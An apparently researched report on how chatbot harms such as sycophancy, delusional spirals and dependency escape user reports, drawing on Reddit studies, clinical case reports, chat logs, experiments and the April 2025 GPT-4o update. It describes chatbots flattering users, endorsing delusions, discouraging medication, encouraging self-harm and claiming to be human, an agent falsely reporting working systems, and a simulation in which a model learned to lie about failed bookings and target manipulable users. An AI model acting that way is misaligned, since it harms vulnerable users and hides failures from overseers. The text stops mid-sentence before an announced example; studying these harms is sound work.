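On a public forum, people can describe any problem in their own words. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google, draws on 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The researchers used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about AI harms and sort them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without starting from an expert list of harms. In a small check, about 30% of the selected posts were not really about AI harm, so the counts are approximate. A post can belong to several subcategories. The table gives a selection.

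| Subcategory | Posts | Share of the 575,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor annoyances | 99,458 | 17% |
| Anxiety about AI and the future | 40,959 | 7% |
| Exposure of personal information | 36,045 | 6% |
| Addiction, dependency and over-reliance | 19,100 | 3% |
| Grief over a changed or discontinued companion | 8,477 | 1.5% |
| Severe mental health crises and self-harm | 5,393 | 0.9% |

Like complaint counts, these numbers partly reflect how easy each harm is to notice. Posts about grief jumped in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew a model that many users were attached to. These users lost it at the same time and knew which company had taken it away, so they could easily name the harm and attribute it. Dependency develops gradually, so there may never be a particular day that prompts a user to post about it.

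None of the 47 subcategories is named after sycophancy or covert persuasion by chatbots. Sycophancy does appear in the posts, since the language model extracted "sycophancy and excessive agreement" as one of the themes. The final scheme covers it mainly by mentioning "emotional validation" in the definitions of dependency and mental health crises. Loss of skill appears only as a symptom of dependency. Biased recommendation algorithms and political propaganda have their own subcategories, but people can post about these only if they notice or fear them.

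The method also requires users to have linked the harm to AI. Rowe and colleagues told the model to exclude posts that did not explicitly mention an AI tool. If a programmer wrote that his coding had gotten worse but did not mention his chatbot, his post would not be in the data.

Even a serious failure can nearly go unreported. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, repeatedly told one user that a system was connected and working. Part of the system had never existed, which the user discovered only by testing it. Someone who trusted the agent and skipped the test would not have known there was a problem to report.

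A search for one kind of harm can find cases that would be categorised as something else in a broad survey. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, used 73 search terms related to sycophancy to collect 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. The concerns they found included delusions, addiction and reliance on ChatGPT for psychological support without professional oversight. One user asked for advice about a colleague, and ChatGPT endorsed every suspicion. The user later realised that the conflict was imaginary. Several accounts of delusion and addiction came from friends, partners or relatives.

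Users also described correcting ChatGPT and being told that they had misunderstood. A user who accepts this has no reason to complain about the mistake. Noshin and Sultana estimate that about 2.6% of the discussion concerned delusions and 1.4% addiction. They counted keywords in posts they had selected for their connection to sycophancy, so these figures do not measure how common either problem is among users.

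### What reports are good for

Reports can reveal a problem even when most affected people don't report it. If 10,000 people have the same unusual reaction to a drug and 94% of cases go unreported, the authorities still receive 600 reports, which may be plenty to start an investigation. Reports are still a poor guide to how common a harm is.

User reports can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit-based categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert list of 24 types of risk. Their categories fully covered 13 of these, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including environmental harm and the concentration of power, which individuals can rarely connect to their own experience. But Reddit users also described harms that the expert list lacked, such as grief for a discontinued companion and the extra work that employees face when managers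 adopt AI too early.

Public complaints about the GPT-4o update reached OpenAI within days. The problem was unusually well suited to social media because it affected many kinds of users and produced funny or alarming screenshots, as Dai, Raji and colleagues point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026). A flaw that affects only a small group, or that makes a dull screenshot, may never attract attention.

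Their proposal, aggregated individual reporting, would replace this luck with a system. People affected by a particular AI product would report specific experiences with it, and an administrator would combine the reports over time to look for patterns. Certain patterns would prompt action such as an investigation or a return to an earlier version of the model. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity. A developer can fix the product quickly but may ignore the results, while an outside body can apply legal or public pressure but knows little beyond what the reports contain. As far as Dai and colleagues know, no AI product in mainstream use has such a system.

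One proposed model for reporting AI harms is the American system for reporting reactions to vaccines. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the reports showed that the extra risk seemed to be limited to younger men, a pattern that no single report could have revealed. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which has to respond. This may help the person who complained, but academics found troubling trends only when they analysed many complaints together.

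Aggregated reporting would mainly raise P(report) in the first section's formula, by giving people an obvious place to report and a reason to think somebody will read what they write. It could also make attribution easier. A patient does not have to prove that a vaccine caused her illness, because analysts can compare the number of reports with the number they would expect without the vaccine. This works because a vaccination has a date and the usual rate of an illness such as myocarditis is known. The comparison is harder to make for chatbots, because a person who has talked to one every day for a year has no single date of exposure, and nobody knows the usual rate of harms such as quarrels between sisters.

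P(notice), the probability that a user notices a harm, is the hardest to improve. Publishing the results might help some people recognise a harm. In an earlier study, participants were unsure whether a system's behaviour was harmful when they didn't know what others had experienced. Combining data can also reveal differences that no individual could see. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching, and found that non-English speakers fared worst. However, this method still relied on each volunteer recognising that they regretted a video.

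In the earlier example of Harm B, even if everyone who noticed the harm reported it, the administrator would hear from only 2% of the people harmed. Dai and colleagues would also let friends and relatives report, which could help when other people can see the harm.

A new system might also get reports mainly from people who already speak up. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Three of the drug studies that Costa and colleagues reviewed found a link between education and reporting, and in all three, better educated patients were more likely to report.

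### When the law obliges a company to look

Several recent laws require AI companies to report harm, but most of these duties begin only once the company knows about an incident. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. The report is due once the provider has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that leads to someone's death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report such incidents.

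None of these reporting duties applies to a harm that nobody has noticed. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks in advance, but it defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A slow decline in the skills or friendships of a million separate users would not qualify.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how their systems perform for as long as these are in use, whether or not anyone complains. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit and education, but usually not general chatbots or companion apps. Eom and colleagues add that the Act's risk framework was designed mainly for AI that performs tasks, and fits poorly with harms that build up over months of conversation. Frik and colleagues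 suggest that companies could use feedback tools to help meet their monitoring duties, but a company that relied mainly on such tools would still miss harms that users do not notice or report.

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made. To comply, they have to monitor what users write, even if nobody has complained. But the count will include only people who put their distress into words, and the law does not require operators to find out what happened to them afterwards.

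## Case reports of users who could not recognise or report harm

California's referral counts will include people who tell a chatbot they are in distress, but some badly harmed users believe they are well, or better than ever, and would not report harm even if the reporting system were perfect. Others know that something is wrong but are too attached, ashamed, young or confused to report it, and some have died. Most of the evidence about these people comes from case reports, in which doctors or journalists describe one person in detail, and from collections of shorter accounts.

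### Loss of insight

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department with his worried partner and a friend. About a week earlier, he had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had since slept about five hours in six nights. He believed that he now had a perfect brain, which scientists should study, and he saw insomnia as his main problem.

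He had also been talking at length to ChatGPT, and he later gave his doctors a transcript. When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT replied that it usually comes with a loss of insight, but that he was "here, checking in, wanting care". It treated his question as a sign that he was well. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug. His doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act because he lacked the insight to consent to admission.

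After two weeks in hospital, he could recognise that the chatbot had amplified his ideas. He later wrote that during the episode he had believed he was "thinking more clearly than ever", and he would probably have given ChatGPT's answers a thumbs-up if asked to rate them then. In the first section's formula, his P(notice) was close to zero until treatment began to work.

Doctors can also miss a chatbot's role in a patient's illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis who had improved little after six weeks on medication. His parents noticed that he was becoming secretive. A support worker he trusted found out that he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. The doctors switched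 him to a monthly injection. As his delusions eased over about three months, he began to say that the chatbot had misled him. If the support worker had not found out about the chatbot, the doctors might have recorded that the patient's illness did not respond to the drug.

Asking patients whether they use a chatbot may not be enough. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, describes published cases in which some patients disclosed that they used a chatbot but not what they had told it.

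### Attachment and shame

The 19-year-old called Noah the only person who understood him, so complaining about Noah would have meant complaining about his closest friend. Attachment can stop users from complaining even after they have noticed the harm and know its source. One user in a collection of chat logs discussed below realised that the chatbot might have lied, but excused it because it might not have known that it was lying. The user added that a true friend wouldn't leave after one fight.

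Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, interviewed nine people who had experienced a delusional spiral, a long series of conversations in which a user and a chatbot build on a false belief. Many had started with practical tasks. During the spiral, some rejected the concerns of people around them, including relatives. Looking back, one used the word "stupid". Another intended to keep using chatbots because they were so useful for work.

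People who feel stupid for believing a chatbot may blame themselves, and Felstiner and colleagues found that self-blame makes people less likely to complain. The interviews probably understate this problem, because people too ashamed to talk about their experience would not have volunteered.

### What relatives report and users do not

The best evidence of how much harm users fail to notice comes from comparing their accounts with those of people close to them. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, collected both through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 95 first-hand accounts and 90 second-hand reports, after removing duplicates and entries with too little detail. First-degree relatives wrote 40 of the second-hand reports,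 partners wrote 27, and friends, in-laws and former partners wrote most of the rest.

Two raters with clinical experience read each account and rated each feature, such as delusions or loss of sleep, as "present", "possibly mentioned", "not mentioned" or "explicitly absent". A third rater settled disagreements, and the results include only features rated "present". Delusions were present in 102 of the 185 accounts (55.1%), and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious.

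| Feature rated as present | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Compulsive chatbot use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

The gap was 53.9 percentage points for isolation and 37.9 for loss of insight. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who lack insight may not recognise their delusions or may not report them, so their cases reach the form only when someone else submits them. Alternatively, relatives may write mainly about the most severe or conspicuous cases.

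Both explanations are probably partly right. Hospital admission rates are almost the same in first-hand and second-hand reports, whereas relatives' reports would probably show many more admissions if relatives simply reported sicker people. Symptoms were ongoing in 24 second-hand reports and only 6 first-hand ones, which fits the idea that relatives write during the illness and users write after it. But all 11 divorces and all 5 losses of child custody appeared in second-hand reports, so relatives do seem to report cases with obvious damage. The form for relatives also asked directly whether the person had become isolated, which may have raised the figure for isolation, but it did not ask about insight.

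Relatives also miss some harms. They rarely mentioned compulsive use, and only one relative described the chatbot encouraging harm, compared with 20 users. Relatives can see that someone has stopped answering the phone, but they usually cannot see what the chatbot wrote, which a developer would need to know to fix the problem.

All four reports of death by suicide are second-hand, since the person who died cannot report it. Such a death becomes known as a possible AI harm only if someone else finds out about the conversations and decides to report them. For example, CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a lawsuit by a mother who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

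Isolated users are less likely to have anyone close enough to report harm on their behalf. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which collects cases from journalism, medical journals and lawsuits, includes a mother's report that a chatbot told her son to stop his medication and described his parents as dangerous. A person who cannot recognise the harm and has lost contact with anyone who might report it would not appear in either column of the table.

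The 185 accounts do not show how common any of this is among chatbot users, because everyone in the sample had chosen to report harm. Nobody checked the accounts against medical records. The raters also had to judge from short descriptions, and they often disagreed. They gave the same rating for delusions in 70.8% of accounts, but some of that agreement would have happened by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

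kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.58 for loss of insight and 0.52 for delusions. The second value implies that chance alone would have produced about 39% agreement on delusions: (0.708 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) = 0.52. Both values are moderate, so different raters might have arrived at somewhat different percentages.

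In most accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update and gave ChatGPT memory across conversations. Morrin and colleagues note both changes but say growing use could also explain the timing. The form could explain it too, since it opened in August 2025 and may have attracted people with recent experiences.

### What the chat logs contain

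Chat logs provide details missing from relatives' accounts because they contain every word the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users. Some users had answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project.

The researchers first read through logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

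More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed sycophancy, and more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion. Both categories are broad. Sycophancy includes summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. This appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages. A clearer sign of sycophancy, telling users that they or their ideas have grand significance, appeared in 37.5%. The delusion category includes chatbots overstating their abilities and users treating the chatbot as a person. Delusional thinking in a narrower sense appeared in 15.5% of users' messages.

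The percentages may also be too high. The researchers checked the model against human raters on 560 examples and found moderate agreement (kappa of 0.566), nearly as good as the humans' agreement with each other (0.613). But among the 280 examples that were random messages, the model found the behaviour in question 49 times, while a majority of the human raters found it only 25 times. Moore and colleagues did not code the logs of unharmed users for comparison, so the study does not establish that chatbots flattered these 19 people more than they flatter other users.

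The logs are more useful for showing how a spiral develops. One user began by discussing physics, came to believe there was a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies, while the chatbot flattered them. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

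A log reached the researchers only if somebody had already recognised the harm. Usually the user had, but relatives supplied some logs, and one of the 19 users had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were limited to people willing and able to report. A user who still believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel would have no reason to volunteer. However, most of these users wrote their messages before they realised that anything was wrong, so the logs record the period of unperceived harm directly, whereas interviews can only reconstruct it from memory.

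### A child and an older man

Of the 13 accounts about under-18s that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 12 were first-hand, although parents might be expected to report on their children's behalf. Perhaps few parents know what their children discuss with chatbots.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after seven days of total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents learned how she had been using a chatbot only when they confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages, starting three months before the hospital visit. The chatbot had told her that a boy or girl she liked returned her feelings, and its replies to her questions about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said she used to stay up for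 five hours at night talking to it and that it was "like a replacement friend", so she probably saw little reason to report it to anyone.

Children who do want to tell someone often do so indirectly, for example by mentioning an injury while asking for help with homework. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, examined whether safety systems are set up to notice this. They reviewed 17 sets of safety categories, including those companies use to filter conversations and those researchers use to test chatbots for children. Of the 144 categories defined clearly enough to classify, 104 describe what the model writes, 25 describe what the user intends and 15 describe the user's condition or the effects on the user. Ten of those 15 concern effects of the AI system itself, such as emotional dependency. None covers a child disclosing that another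 person is hurting them.

In such a case the chatbot did not cause the abuse, but it may be the only one the child has told. Egal and Taskin sent five invented messages of this kind to six popular chatbots. None of the 30 replies included the sort of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. But all six chatbots recognised abuse when a child explicitly described what was happening to a friend and asked how to keep it secret.

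Adding a category would not solve the problem. Children often say things like "my dad yelled at me", so a sensitive detector would flag thousands of ordinary complaints. Alerting a parent could also be dangerous if the parent is the abuser.

Older adults with failing memory or judgment may suspect that something is wrong but be unable to check. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, describes the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey. He had had a stroke in 2017, had recently been getting confused, and was waiting for a dementia screening. He began chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a flirtatious AI character that Meta had created. He told it about his stroke and his confusion, and asked several times whether it was real. It assured him that it was, and gave him an address in New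 York and a door code.

In March 2025, a man packed a bag to visit a chatbot he had been talking to on Messenger. His wife thought a scammer was luring him to the city, and his family tried all day to stop him. That evening, he fell while hurrying to catch a train, and he died three days later. The day after the fall, his family searched his calls and texts but found no trace of the friend he had planned to visit. They then opened Messenger and found the conversation with the chatbot. If they had not found it, they might have gone on blaming a human scammer. The chat began with a notice that AI generates the messages, but the chatbot's first few replies had pushed the notice off the screen.

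### From single cases to causes and numbers

A single well-documented case can prove that a harm is possible. The transcript shows a chatbot inviting Wongbandue, who was confused, to a meeting, and he fell fatally on the way there. So few steps separate the messages from the journey that no control group is needed to connect them.

The cause is much harder to establish when the harm is psychosis. Shah and Morrin consider drugs the more likely cause of their patient's episode, and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. The 13-year-old had a family history of mood disorder, had probably caught a virus and was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Her doctors eventually diagnosed bipolar disorder. Mania can also make people sleepless and talkative, so heavy chatbot use could be a result of mania as well as a cause. For reasons like these, *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that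 the published cases can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions, but cannot establish that they cause or worsen psychosis.

Counting cases does not show how common they are either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, and at least 14 deaths that press reports linked to delusional spirals. These figures depend on who came forward and which stories journalists pursued. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) calls the scale of the problem unclear. Company estimates of users in crisis and searches of psychiatric records, both covered in later sections, avoid some of this self-selection.

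The collections also overlap. The Human Line Project supplied all the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed and some of the Stanford logs, and Yang and colleagues interviewed many of the people who shared those logs. Some had already told their stories to journalists. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between studies with independently recruited participants.

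Researchers can use past cases to test new chatbots without waiting for anyone else to be harmed. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals to build 677 conversation histories. The researchers gave these histories to newer chatbots, used a language model to check the replies for 16 behaviours associated with spirals, and compared the results with the original chatbot's replies. The newer chatbots still showed such behaviours.

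## Experiments in which users rate flattering answers highly

Most chatbot users are not in crisis like the people in these cases, but many encounter milder flattery. Experiments can test how this flattery affects ordinary adults, and whether they rate flattering answers lower when those answers mislead them.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models approve of what a user has done or plans to do. They gave the models 3,027 requests for advice and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000 cases, the forum had voted that they were. Another language model then sorted the replies:

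endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

On the requests for advice, human replies approved 39% of the time, while the models approved about 87% of the time on average, a difference of 48 percentage points. The models approved in 51% of the forum cases, where the human figure is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

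The study's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, is a gap in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* understated the difference by reporting it as "49 percent more likely". On the requests for advice, the models were about 2.2 times as likely as humans to approve (87% versus 39%).

However, the formula leaves out replies that take no clear side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice counted, so the 87% describes fewer than a third of its replies. The models included GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn from ChatGPT, and newer models may behave differently.

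The approval was often hard to spot. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) quotes a reply to someone who had pretended for two years to be unemployed in front of a girlfriend. Without saying that the lie was right, the reply described it as "unconventional" but apparently motivated by a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

### What the flattery did, and how people rated it

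Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They registered their analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel taken from the forum, without knowing how the forum had voted. They were randomly assigned to read either a reply that endorsed their behaviour or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. The flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

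The table shows how far the flattering version moved people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical version.

| | Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone (804) | Imagined quarrel, "human" or "AI" author (801) | Live chat about a real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
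| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated their being in the right at about 5.2, compared with 4.2 for the others. In messages to the other person in the quarrel, half of the participants who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received criticism.

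A company that compared the two chatbots by user ratings, or by how many people meant to come back, would have chosen the flattering one. Its users would not have warned it either, since participants rated both as equally objective. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford that users know chatbots flatter them, but do not know that the flattery is making them more self-centred and "more morally dogmatic".

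Participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower when it was labelled as written by an AI than when the same reply was labelled as written by a human, but it influenced them just as much. Replacing a warm tone with a machine-like one did not reduce the effect on their judgment either.

The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral condition. The comparison chatbot gave disapproving replies, so some of the one-point gap in the live chat may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval. In the live chat, the researchers also heard only one side of each conflict, and some participants may have been in the right. All three experiments measured what people intended to do just after reading or chatting, so they do not show whether anyone lost a friend.

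These problems matter less for the ratings. Even in the imagined quarrels, where a crowd had judged the user to be at fault, people rated the reply that sided with the user higher. It is unclear from one conversation whether they would go on liking such replies. Later sections cover longer trials, which suggest that a chatbot's appeal can fade over weeks, and ratings of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which offer a check outside the laboratory.

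### The exchange in *Science*

In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University agreed that the study's randomised experiments establish cause, and described sycophancy as a predictable result of training models on what users prefer. But he questioned the human baseline. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes his point that people are also likely to behave sycophantically in real social life. A friend who has to see you again may well take your side, unlike a stranger on a forum, who can be blunt without consequences.

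In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the quarrel because users often see AI as neutral. Paid online workers gave results similar to the forum's. They say it is an open question whether close friends would agree with the user more or less often than chatbots do.

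If friends flatter people as much as chatbots do, the chatbots would look less unusual, but this would not affect the experiments, which compared two chatbots with each other. A person who consulted both a friend and a chatbot would get the same bad advice from both.

Meng also worried that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and so attract fewer users. Cheng and colleagues replied that their experiment had varied warmth separately from agreement, and that warmth did not account for the harm. A chatbot can therefore keep a friendly tone while telling users they were wrong. But participants gave higher ratings to agreement itself, so a company whose chatbot disagreed more often might still lose some users.

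### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before OpenAI releases a new version of ChatGPT, it runs automated tests, asks experienced staff to try the version, and runs an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test compares versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that users preferred the answers of one candidate version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back every day.

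The automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that something was off, though OpenAI says that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to the excessive validation and set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to how users responded than to these concerns.

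Ratings had also helped to produce the behaviour. OpenAI thinks that the new reward based on thumbs data, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose training scores each answer as follows, where w is the weight on user ratings:

score = (1 − w) × quality + w × predicted user rating

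An honest answer has a quality of 0.8 and a predicted rating of 0.5, while a flattering one has a quality of 0.6 and a predicted rating of 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings (w) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours the honest answer when the weight w is below 1/3 and flattery when it is above 1/3, even when quality still counts for more than ratings.

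OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost at once. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In this episode, users' ratings failed to reveal the sycophancy and helped cause it, but their public complaints exposed it within days. Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over worrying behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

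The complaints revealed only part of the problem, however. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. But the March version had improved ChatGPT's mathematics and coding, and it became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. Users had noticed a sudden jump in flattery that made ChatGPT look ridiculous, but they complained much less about the milder flattery that remained.

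An earlier sign had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received a stream of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. A system that sorted messages into praise and complaints would have filed these under praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT, and three of those people died. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress.

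### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. The protests were larger than in August.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o partly for safety, but gave other reasons in public. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models had incorporated what people liked about GPT-4o and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates demand, since only paying users could choose the model, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. A *Wall Street Journal* report, republished by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, cites people briefed on the decision who said that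 OpenAI had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move users to safer alternatives.

The protesters gave many reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer, told the *Journal* that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt, helped him manage chronic pain and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Cheng and colleagues would predict the opposite for an average user, but an average doesn't rule out experiences like his.

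*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for things like creative work. One user had treated it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Others objected to having no say, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

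Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used a language model to sort 61,846 posts from the two protests and the months between them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could give two reasons. These shares are provisional because Wu has so far checked how the language model sorted reasons on only 200 posts.

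*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, draws on research into lost AI companions to describe the protests as grief over an attachment rather than a rational assessment of what the new models could do. The posts only partly fit this description. Grief was common, but a business that loses a tool it has built its work around has a practical complaint. Some protesters also had good reason to feel mocked, because OpenAI, as Wu notes, asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5.

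Protesters also opposed safety measures directly. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, 21% objected to this switching, to safety mechanisms or to other changes in how the model responded. Being switched to a different model mid-conversation could itself upset someone who was coping well.

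These complaints are good evidence that the withdrawal hurt some people, but poor evidence about whether it did more good than harm, because people it hurt were more likely to post than people it helped. Users who missed GPT-4o knew what they had lost, whereas a user who would have become delusional with GPT-4o but was using GPT-5 instead had no way of knowing this.

There were also fewer protesters than posts. Wu's 61,846 posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each, and Lai's came from only 381 accounts.

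Usage figures added to the pressure that the protests put on OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

### Manipulating two users in a hundred

GPT-4o flattered so many people that some were bound to object. Flattery would be much harder to detect if a model flattered only the users who would never object. Williams and Carroll produced this selective flattery in a 2024 simulation, months before the GPT-4o update.

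The experiments started with small models that had already had safety training, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. For example, when a booking tool failed, the assistant learned to tell users that their booking had gone through, because the simulated users could not see the error and rated bad news poorly.

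In the therapy conversations, Williams and Carroll made only some of the users manipulable, meaning that they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging things like drug use. Background details suggested that these users were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model still learned to target them when they made up only 2% of users. It also learned to target them when the details did not mention gullibility, so it needed only some way to tell the two groups apart.

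Ratings from 98% of users could not override those from the other 2% because training does not have to settle on one answer for everybody. If the model can distinguish between the groups, it can raise its total reward by keeping the answers that most users like and changing only the ones it gives to the rest.

Average ratings hide this change or make it look like an improvement. Suppose most users give a thumbs-up 70% of the time, both before and after training, while for the manipulable 2% the share rises from 50% to 90%:

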